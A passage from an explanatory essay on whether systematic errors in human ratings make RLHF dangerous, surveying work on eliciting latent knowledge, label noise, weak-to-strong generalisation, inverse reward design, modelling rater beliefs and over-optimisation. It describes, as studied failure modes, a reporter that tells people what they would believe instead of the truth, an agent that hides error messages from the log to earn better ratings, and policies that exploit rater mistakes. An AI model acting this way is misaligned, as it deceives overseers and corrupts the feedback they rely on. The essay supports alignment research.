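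Most of the report covers the case where the labels contain no errors. Both reporters then fit the training data perfectly, so the result depends on what else the training method favours. A preference for simplicity can favour the translator when translation is easy, as it is if the predictor represents the world as rigid objects. The translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor, while a simulator must contain the person's entire model of the world. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the person. If the predictor works with molecules, atoms or quantum fields, even "how many people are in the room?" needs a long translation, and at some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

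Favouring faster models gives a similar result. The simulator has to reason through the person's whole model to answer one question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has, say, ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer may take a lot of computation. The simulator may need less if the training questions do not require difficult inferences. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the one about simplicity, and thought a clever choice of training questions might still give the translator the advantage. Having people label with the help of AI also makes the simulator's task harder, because it must then reproduce the judgement of an assisted person.

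They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, whereas a simulator needs the finished footage to determine what a person would see. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera so well that nobody will ever find out. At that point, the predictor can already establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as either fact is settled will answer sooner than the translator but give the wrong answer.

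The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, on a contest for solutions to the problem, describes how a reporter could defeat another group of proposals. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage. Its answers then vary with the internal state, as a translator's would, but they carry no information about the diamond beyond what the footage shows. This trick is much simpler and faster than translation whenever simulation is.

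These counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely, because the Center was looking for a training method that works in the worst case. One coherent way to fail was enough to reject a proposal. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, but their arguments show that nobody can yet guarantee this. This claim is weaker than item 20, but it applies even to raters who never make a mistake.

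Their appendix on data errors connects the two problems. If the training method favours the translator, it will still find the translator when the labels contain a few systematic errors. The margin can be written as a simple inequality. Let D be the advantage that the method gives the translator for being simpler or faster, N the number of labels, ε the share with systematic errors, and g the loss that the simulator avoids on each error by copying it. Training that minimises the total of loss and penalties then prefers the translator as long as

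g · ε · N < D

If g is 1 and D is 50, training can tolerate 50 systematic errors and still produce the translator. That is 5% of 1,000 labels but only 0.05% of 100,000. More data makes the problem worse, because the evidence for the simulator keeps growing while the translator's advantage stays the same. Christiano and colleagues similarly estimate that a method that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, and that one that needs a billion requires a far lower rate. They still thought errors in the data were easier to deal with than a training method that favours the simulator. Developers could, for instance, look for the few examples with an unusual influence on the result and have people recheck them.

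### What label noise shows

Turner pointed to experimental evidence that networks tolerate far more error than this. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise images, using a fixed set of correctly labelled images diluted with many randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognised 91% of the test images. On the harder CIFAR-10 collection, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

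The label frequencies make this result less strange. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest noise level, images of a 3 were labeled "3" about 10.9% of the time and each of the other nine digits about 9.9% of the time. A network that reproduced these frequencies exactly would still rank the right digit first, and test accuracy depends only on the top-ranked answer.

Uniform noise like this is random error, and item 20 is about systematic error. But Rolnick and colleagues also tried structured noise, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. They made one wrong digit more and more common until it was as common as the right one. They ran three versions, using the digits that networks most often confuse, the digits that networks least often confuse, and digits in random order. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the right label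 was slightly more common than the wrong one. When the two were equally common, accuracy dropped, by Wentworth's reading of the graph, from nearly 90% to about 50%.

Turner and Wentworth drew opposite conclusions from this in a LessWrong discussion. Turner argued that labelling 1s as 7s often, though not most of the time, is an error with a compact description. If item 20 were right, test performance should get noticeably worse as such errors become more common, but it hardly did. Turner counted this as evidence against item 20 and wrote, "We just don't live in a world where this issue is an obvious lethality."

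Wentworth replied that the network may have learned the error. If people label 1s as 7s in 20% of cases, a well-fitted network gives "7" a probability of about 20% when shown a 1. It still ranks "1" first, so the test counts its answer as correct. On this account, accuracy should barely change while the wrong label is less common than the right one, fall to about half when the two are equally common, and drop almost to zero when the wrong label is more common. Item 20 is about the last case, where people's most common answer is wrong. Rolnick and colleagues didn't test that case, so the drop to almost zero is Wentworth's extrapolation, though it is hard to see what else a network could do with labels that are mostly wrong in the same way.

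Another reply in the discussion objected that accuracy should then stay flat under uniform noise, because the right label is always the most common, but the measured curves decline steadily as noise increases. The decline appears even on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the test accepts the right label anywhere in the network's top five. Limited data probably explains much of this. Adding noise shrinks the right label's lead, and a network needs more examples to detect a smaller lead. Rolnick and colleagues found that a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when there were ten noisy labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. With enough data, networks reached similar accuracy at every noise level. Wentworth's explanation therefore seems right when data is plentiful but incomplete for the networks in the graphs.

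A more serious limitation of the experiment as a test of item 20 is that the wrong labels depended only on the digit, not on anything else in the image. A sloppily written 1 was no more likely to be labeled a 7 than a neat one. Raters' errors, by contrast, usually depend on a feature of the particular case, such as a confident tone. Wentworth also thought the experiment was not very relevant to item 20 either way.

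Suppose every card in a deck should read 0, but somebody has replaced a third of them with 1s. If the replacements are random, the best guess for each card is 0, and a learner that always guesses 0 will be right about every card in the original deck. If every third card is a 1, a good learner picks up the pattern, predicts 1 for every third card, and is wrong about a third of the original deck, even though the share of replaced cards is the same.

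A classifier can have the wrong probabilities and still give the right label, because only its top-ranked answer counts. This mostly doesn't hold in RLHF, where the policy is trained on the reward model's scores. Errors that narrow the right answer's lead therefore affect training even when that answer still ranks first.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to the situation in item 20, because the wrong labels in their study depended on the content of each question. They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, researchers at OpenAI had a small language model supervise a large one, in three steps:

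1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples. Many of these labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated what share of the gap between the small model and the well-taught large one the student had recovered:

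share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy measured against the correct answers, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on those answers. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, and so would recover none of it.

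Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On the third task, training reward models for ChatGPT, they usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly for systems more capable than people.

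The "correct answers" in the ChatGPT task were people's own comparisons of responses, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict human raters, including their mistakes. The 10% figure measures how far students overcame a small model's errors, so it cannot show whether they would overcome human errors.

Turner cited the study because stronger students did better with the same weak supervisor. But Burns and colleagues also found signs of copying. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language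 tasks. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because finding that moment requires the correct answers.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought developers could estimate when to stop training from similar tasks with reliable labels. The participant suggested that this might keep stronger students from ever doing worse than weaker ones, but that performance would eventually level off because training would have to end so early.

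Wentworth estimated how much of the students' remaining error came from copying, using approximate values from the graphs for the language tasks. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time. When it was right, the student agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the student was wrong on 10% of 60%, or 6% of all questions. When the supervisor was wrong, the student agreed with it perhaps 70% of the time, which adds 70% of 40%, or 28%. The student was therefore wrong on about 34% of questions. Wentworth attributed 28 of those 34 points to copied errors and called copying the main obstacle to better performance.

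A reply pointed out that this counts every shared mistake as a copied one. Two models may get hard questions wrong for the same reason even if both learned from correct answers. When the student was about the same size as the supervisor, the two made very similar predictions, and they would have done so without any weak labels. The two causes are especially hard to separate because Burns and colleagues had turned every language task into a choice between two options. When the student and supervisor were both wrong on one of these questions, they always gave the same answer.

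Comparing the student with the same model trained on correct answers gives a better estimate. Burns and colleagues report that models trained this way averaged 82% on a selection of the language tasks. If that ceiling applied to Wentworth's case, the large model would have been wrong on 18% of questions anyway, and the weak labels would account for about 16 of the 34 points of error. These figures come from different sets of tasks and possibly different sizes of model, so 16 is only a rough guide. Still, a supervisor at 60%, a student at 66% and a ceiling at 82% imply that the student recovered 27% of the gap, close to the 25% or so that Burns and colleagues give for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. On this estimate, copying explains around half of the student's errors, much less than Wentworth estimated but still a large effect.

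Turner pointed out that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them and nothing in training discouraged it. If premise 2 described real networks well, we might expect larger students to agree with the mistakes more often. Part of the trend must come from ability, since a more capable model gets more of the hard questions right. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may also struggle to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data.

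"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests a loss term that rewards the student model for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor's label disagrees. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks, measured between the supervisor's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels, from about 25% to nearly 80%. The gain came mainly from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Training can therefore sometimes draw on a model's existing grasp of a task instead of the labels, but only if the model's initial answers are usually better than the labels.

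### Errors that are easy to predict

Whether the students' resistance to error would carry over to human raters depends on how easily a model can predict the raters' errors. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They built simple students and gave each supervisor only a subset of its student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. These students did hardly any better than their supervisors. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the students far outperformed the labels.

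Next they altered the correct answers to real language tasks in several ways, keeping the number of errors the same. In one version they flipped the labels of the longest questions, an error that is very simple to describe. Students learned this error much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

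In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion, so a student could fit its training labels just by repeating that opinion. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to about 5% on average. This setup is artificial, but it shows that a capable network will copy errors when copying is the easiest way to fit the labels. The commenter who had criticised Wentworth's arithmetic also thought this appendix was the best reason to doubt that the study's main results carry over.

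People's errors probably lie somewhere between these cases. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and comparatively little text that shows a small model's mistakes, so human mistakes should be easier for them to predict. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiments and the supervision of future systems, and warn that it may make their results look too good. The results may also look too good because their large models had probably already been trained on texts about many of the topics tested, written by people who knew the answers. A system asked to go beyond human knowledge would have no such texts.

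A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reaches a compatible result. It derives upper and lower bounds on the error of a student trained on a weak model's labels. The bounds show that the student is limited mainly by the weak model's quality and the training objective. The paper also advises against training for too long, because the student then overfits the weak labels. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a student that predicts quantities outperforms the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree.

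Squared error, the simplest measure for such tasks, shows why disagreement matters. Let f be the correct answers, t the teacher's labels and s the student's best fit to those labels. Suppose the student can represent the correct answers, and can also represent any mixture of two functions it can represent. A version of Pythagoras's theorem then gives

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖t − f‖² − ‖t − s‖²

The left side is the student's error, and the right side is the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them. If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The gain comes entirely from the part of the teacher's labels that the student cannot reproduce. If the student can reproduce all the labels, then s equals t, the disagreement is zero, and the student inherits all of the teacher's errors.

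A large network can represent almost any rule that a person could state in a sentence, so given enough examples, it can reproduce an error that is "compactly describable". Human raters and reward models both penalize hedged answers, and this may be one such error.

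## Whether the errors can be modelled and subtracted

If a short rule describes an error, the error is easy for a network to copy, but it should also be easy to correct. In the medical example, raters added 3 units for a confident tone, so the plain, correct answer scored 1 unit behind instead of 2 ahead. A developer who knows about the bonus can subtract 3 units from every confident answer and recover the true gap. If an AI could learn how people err in general, it could fit their ratings perfectly and still separate the mistakes from the intended target. It would then use ratings as evidence about what people want, rather than pursue high ratings for their own sake.

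Random errors are routine to correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimisation that needs only the share of flipped votes, and the same arithmetic works on vote shares. With 20% of votes flipped, the plain answer won 73% of the time, and (0.73 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) recovers the original 88%. The formula fails at a flip rate of 50%, where the denominator is zero and the votes carry no information. To correct a systematic error, a developer also has to know which answers it affects, in which direction and by how much.

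### Feedback as a clue to the goal

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to hand-written reward functions. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally drives straight through the lava.

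Their method treats the written reward as an observation and asks which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at the job. The training environment contained no lava, so a designer who hates lava and one who does not mind it could have written the same function. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around it.

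Applying the same reasoning to ratings would make an AI cautious about outputs unlike any that people had rated. It would not help with confident wrong answers that raters saw and approved. The method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment, but the errors in item 20 are in the training data.

The year before, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had proposed a more general framework, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it.

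In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person chose without considering the robot, they would make two staples. The robot would conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, for a total value of about 47. If the person makes one of each instead, their own two items are worth 0.02 less, but they show the robot that paperclips and staples are nearly equal in value. The robot then makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

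A choice that looks slightly wrong in isolation can therefore be the most informative one. But the robot can interpret that choice only if it knows how the person chooses, and a person who makes two staples by mistake will mislead it. The framework gives the robot the right aim but does not include a model of human error.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) develops a method for larger games and notes that earlier work mostly used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with performance guarantees for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly.

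*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two specific errors into the inference. The first is false belief, such as not knowing that a restaurant has closed. The second is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward d days away is divided by 1 + kd. With k equal to 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are about $3.44 and $3.23. Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

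One algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discount rates are, given a person's choices. In one test, a person walking through a small town ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A standard model infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because one of the routes is best explained by the person setting out for the cafe and giving in to temptation on the way.

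Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar routes, and these people too gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. This shows that the algorithm's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct, since the walkers were invented. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, use a similar approach to model people who plan with limited effort, and can infer a goal even from a plan that fails. In both cases, the researchers decided in advance what kinds of mistake a person might make.

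### The same choices from opposite preferences

Without such a decision, the problem has no solution. Mindermann and Armstrong proved this in 2018, in the paper discussed earlier. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into choices and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the choices, p(R), and tries to infer R and p from them.

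Suppose a rater always prefers an accurate answer to a vague one, and a vague answer to a false one. Let R be a reward of 2 for accurate answers, 1 for vague ones and 0 for false ones. The rater's choices fit both a competent rater with reward R, who always picks the answer with the higher reward, and a perfectly mistaken rater with reward −R, who always picks the answer with the lower reward.

| Answers on offer | Choice | Competent rater, reward R | Perfectly mistaken rater, reward −R |
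|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or vague | Accurate | 2 is higher than 1 | −2 is lower than −1 |
| Vague or false | Vague | 1 is higher than 0 | −1 is lower than 0 |
| Accurate or false | Accurate | 2 is higher than 0 | −2 is lower than 0 |

The mistaken rater loves falsehood but always fails to get it. This is absurd, but no set of choices can rule it out, because the two raters would make the same choice in every possible case. Asking them what they want does not help either, because answering is also behaviour, and the mistaken rater would get that wrong too.

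Other explanations also fit the rater's choices. The rater might want nothing and choose out of habit, or might always want exactly what they choose and never make a mistake. The second explanation is the dangerous one in practice, because it treats a bias towards confident answers as a real preference for confidence. Ordinary RLHF makes the same assumption, except that it allows for random error.

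For any behaviour and any reward, the theorem guarantees that some planner connects them. Mindermann and Armstrong also use an earlier result to show that an AI that picks a reward compatible with the behaviour and maximises it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the loss under the worst possible combination of policy and true reward.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, a competent rater and a perfectly mistaken one are almost equally simple explanations of the ratings. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program for one into a program for the other.

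A preference for simplicity can even favour the wrong explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanation "This person wants whatever they choose" adds only a brief instruction to that description, so it is close to the shortest possible. An explanation that people would accept has to contain more, because it must specify how far each choice reflects a bias. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good explanation of their behaviour would have to include the size of the effect for each product.

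The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, since somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The proofs therefore apply to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is complicated. They support this with evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even the same person's judgment differs from one occasion to another.

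Christiano had made a related point in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to turn that table into any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thought this was still far from solved, and that progress in cognitive science might show only that the question was badly defined.

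Christiano's argument explains why better machine learning would not help. A perfectly accurate model of human choices, like the human simulator, only allows an AI to do what people would do, mistakes included. To do better than people, the AI needs to know which parts of their behaviour to discard. He therefore calls the model of their errors "the main affair", and no amount of data on behaviour can show whether such a model is right. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

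### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies an easier case, in which raters reason well but do not see everything. Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues assumed that a rater looks at a partial record, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the record by its average value under that belief. They worked out what RLHF would learn from such ratings.

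In one example, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can hide error messages by redirecting them, so if the log contains nothing about a package, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped package 0. A rater who thinks the two explanations are equally likely gives the missing entry a value of −3. Hiding the error then scores better than showing it, although it is worse. The agent loses this incentive only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at five in six or higher.

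Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, but the agent can add a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the log to prove that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues define a failure of each kind by comparing the trained policy with one that is truly optimal:

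- Deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates the trained policy's results by more on average, and the policy looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates the trained policy's results by less on average, but the policy achieves less of real value.

They prove that if RLHF's best policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not best by RLHF's standard, RLHF's policy must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. The main step is short:

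apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that RLHF prefers raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the gap between them grows. This gap equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so it can grow only if the overestimate rises or the underestimate falls. The definition of deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive.

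Lang and colleagues then asked what happens if the developers know exactly what the rater sees and believes. Sometimes this knowledge is enough to correct for the rater's errors. In the example with the long log, it lets the developers work out the true value of every outcome from the ratings, apart from a constant that affects no decision.

In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The rating therefore gives only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater thinks they are equally likely and the average is 4, the two cases could be worth 4 each, or one could be worth −100 and the other 108. A system that settled on 108 for success with hidden errors would keep hiding them, even with a perfect model of the rater. In general, a change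 in values does not affect the ratings if it leaves all of the rater's averages the same.

The researchers tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, but RLHF with a correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine which policy was best. The problems were tiny, and the researchers chose the rater's beliefs themselves.

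Nobody could write down a real rater's beliefs about every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs using a smaller number of features that people care about. It cites an early experiment in which raters approved of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but only hovered in front of the camera. If a system's model of the raters included their false belief that the ball was in the hand, the system could credit their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

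Modelling raters' beliefs removes all ambiguity if those beliefs vary enough to separate the value of each feature from the others. The model need not be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the raters' true beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representation of the world, but their paper is theoretical and does not try this.

### How much a few assumptions can settle

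Mindermann and Armstrong wrote that their result is "no reason for despair". The theorem applies to people too, yet people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would determine the rest.

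In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on comparisons from several simulated experts, some of whom consistently preferred the worse option. The method learns a trust value for each expert, which is positive for reliable experts, near zero for those who answer at random and negative for those whose votes it should reverse. Reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value leaves all predictions unchanged, so this method also needs an assumption to choose between R and −R.

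Hosseini and colleagues determined the sign of the reward by assuming that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones. They started the reward at zero and trusted every expert equally, so the first step of training worked like a majority vote. The method found the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed, but the wrong sign in all 200 runs with one reliable expert and three reversed.

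A majority assumption is reasonable when a few raters are careless or malicious, but much less so for the errors in item 20, which most raters may share. If three raters in four overrate confident wrong answers, a method like this would treat those three as reliable on such questions and might reverse the votes of the careful one. Other methods, including one protocol for debate between AI systems, assume a limit on how often people err.

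Gold labels are answers known to be right by a better method than the ratings, so a developer who has them doesn't need to trust the majority. Suppose a developer collects pairs of answers that experts have checked and found equally good, with one answer in each pair written more confidently. If raters choose the confident answer 95% of the time, the bonus for confidence is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or about 3 units, and the developer can subtract it. The votes alone could not show whether the preference for confidence is an error, but the gold labels can, because the developer has decided to judge answers by their accuracy.

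Detecting a small bias requires many comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example of an error, linked to raters' condition when they judge, that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. A developer would need about 1,100 comparisons to distinguish that shift from chance at two standard errors, and another 1,100 for every other kind of question on which the bias might differ.

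Some developers already use gold labels to look for errors. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled a set of comparisons under a strict protocol, while language models labelled a much larger set. The developers tested their reward model against the strict labels and collected new labels for examples like those it got wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares preference models with people on pairs that differ in features such as length or flattery, and finds that the models disagree with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. That test treats the majority as correct, so it detects errors that a model has added or exaggerated but misses errors that most people share.

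Removing a known bias can have side effects. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that deleting all the training examples with biased formatting reduced the bias only partly and made the reward model substantially worse on a general benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead estimates how each training pair affects the model's reliance on surface cues, then reweights the pairs to reduce that reliance.

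These methods work best on questions that experts can answer. A developer who wants to correct ratings on harder questions must assume that the bias is the same there, and has no gold labels to check that assumption against.

### The effect of a slightly wrong correction

No model of human error will be exact, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model causes a small or a large mistake in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that either can happen when a system learns from watching people act, which is closely related to learning from ratings.

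In the worst case, a model of the person can be arbitrarily close to the truth, in every situation and for every possible reward, and still lead to an enormous error. The proof uses a hypothetical person who differs from the model only in the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

Their positive result assumes that the person's behaviour responds smoothly to what they want. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them never makes them switch to vanilla. A constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Then

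average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Halving this error halves the bound, so work on better models of people yields steady gains.

In simulations, Hong and colleagues gave artificial players biases such as short-sightedness or too much faith in their control over events. Small errors in the model of these players produced small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to how they played, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved, with no sudden failures.

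This is encouraging, but the researchers were inferring a single number and knew its true value. Their theory also assumes that only one reward fits the data once the model of the person is right, which sets aside the problem Mindermann and Armstrong identified. Hong and colleagues warn that if the smoothness assumption fails, the inference could be catastrophically wrong without anyone noticing.

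The type of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that models the right type of bias with inference that assumes only random mistakes. Some biases made people's goals easier to infer, and wrongly assuming random mistakes harmed accuracy far more than the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider, and a system that assumes foresight infers that they do not much want the larger one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models give wrong answers.

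In the medical example, a good but imperfect correction would still leave some errors. If the true bonus for confidence is 3 units and the developer subtracts 2.5, the plain answer leads by 1.5 units instead of 2, which restores the correct ranking. But when the correct answer is better by only 0.3 units, the confident wrong answer still wins by 0.2. The corrected reward still adds half a unit for a confident tone, so a policy trained on it can keep raising its score by sounding more certain than it should.

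## What strong optimisation does to a reward that contains errors

Premise 3 is that fully maximising the fitted ratings is catastrophic. A leftover half-unit bonus for a confident tone does not seem catastrophic. It would produce some overconfident medical answers, which people already live with. Eli Tyre raised this difficulty with John Wentworth in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre granted that biased ratings would make a reward wrong in places, and that people would lose something there, but asked why a reward that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should be lethal.

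Wentworth answered that an approximate reward is safe only if it is roughly right everywhere. If it is accurate on nearly all outputs but wildly wrong on a few, a strong enough search will end up at those few.

### Errors that are small on average

A little algebra supports both halves of this answer. Let V be the true value of an output and r its rating, and suppose that no rating is off by more than ε. If ŷ is the output with the highest rating and y* the one with the highest true value, then

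V(ŷ) ≥ r(ŷ) − ε ≥ r(y*) − ε ≥ V(y*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no output has a higher rating than ŷ. Perfect maximisation therefore loses at most 2ε, however many outputs the search covers. If ε is small, premise 3 is false.

A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose the true value of a system's honest outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and raters score these outputs correctly. One output in 1,000 fools the raters, who give it a 6 although its true value is −5. On average, the ratings are too high by about 0.01. A developer who checked 100 random outputs against gold labels would have a 90% chance of finding no error.

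Now the developer generates a number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating, a simple form of optimisation called best-of-n sampling.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that at least one fools the raters | Average rating of the chosen output | Average true value of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −2.0 |
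| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 6.0 | −5.0 |

True value rises at first, because a larger set of honest outputs includes better ones. It peaks at about 1.9 with around 50 outputs and then collapses. The rating keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see steady progress. The rows differ only in the amount of searching, and the raters are equally reliable throughout. If the raters instead misjudged every output by 0.01, the loss of true value could never exceed 0.02.

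*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a smaller example, with three possible answers. Two are common, each with a probability of 49%, and have a true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but it also has a spurious feature that raises its reward. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary outputs. A perfect maximiser still chooses the third answer, because that answer's reward is 0.02 higher than the first's.

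Tyre doubted that such failures always come from unusual cases. At 20, Tyre had tried to maximise the number of pages read per day and predictably drifted towards light, easy books. Such books are not unusual, and page count was just a poor measure of what Tyre wanted from reading. The inequality covers this case too, since page count greatly overrates easy books. It holds whether the overrated outputs are rare or common, although rare ones are harder to notice.

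Under the inequality, a maximiser can tolerate rating errors as long as raters never greatly overrate a poor output and do not greatly underrate the best one. Wentworth similarly accepts that large errors may do no harm among bad outputs with low ratings, because a maximiser avoids those outputs anyway.

The example assumes that some outputs fool raters this badly. Studies of raters have mostly found smaller distortions, but they are poorly suited to finding rare, large ones. An error that occurs in one output in 1,000 would be absent from a sample of 300 about three-quarters of the time.

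### How far a score can rise before quality falls

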